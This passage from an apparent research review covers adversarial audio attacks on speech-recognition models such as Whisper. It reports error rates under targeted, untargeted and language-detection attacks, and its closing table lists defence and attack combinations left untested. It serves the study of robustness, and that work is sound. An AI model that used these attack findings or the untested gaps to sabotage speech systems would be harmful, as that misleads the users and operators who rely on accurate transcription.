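| Whisper small, multilingual | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 9 of 17 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 14 of 17 |

Whisper small handled random noise far better than the SpeechBrain model but did no better under the untargeted attack. For Whisper large, the attack did about as much damage as random noise with a hundred times its sound pressure. Targeted attacks on Whisper large needed stronger perturbations, with an average ratio of 26.6 dB. That average conflicts with the paper's rule of counting only successes above 30 dB, so the number of successes for this model is uncertain.

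The multilingual versions are also vulnerable because they first detect the language being spoken. An attack targeting only this detection step, at 45 dB, pushed the word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of the training data.

Olivier and Raj also tried smoothing on Whisper base, one of the smaller models. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, the word error rate under an untargeted attack at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the rate without an attack rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. They don't say whether they designed the attack to account for the noise. A masked attack could also use a much stronger perturbation than 35 dB permits, as Szurley and Kolter's did.

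### Untested combinations

None of the experiments on Whisper used a masked attack, and the newest experiment in this group is from 2023. The table lists what these papers tested, and "not tested" refers only to these papers.

| Defence | Masked attack that ignores the defence | Masked attack that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on a single copy | DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso | Not tested |
| Noise with word-by-word voting | Not tested | DeepSpeech 2, sound samples only |
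| Adversarial training | Not tested | Not tested |
| Vocoder | DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso | DeepSpeech 2 only |
| WaveGuard | Lingvo | Not tested |
| AudioPure | Not in the main experiments | Not in the main experiments |
| Dompteur | Kaldi, no successes | Not tested; the adaptive attack was unmasked |
| Smoothing on Whisper | Not tested | Not tested |
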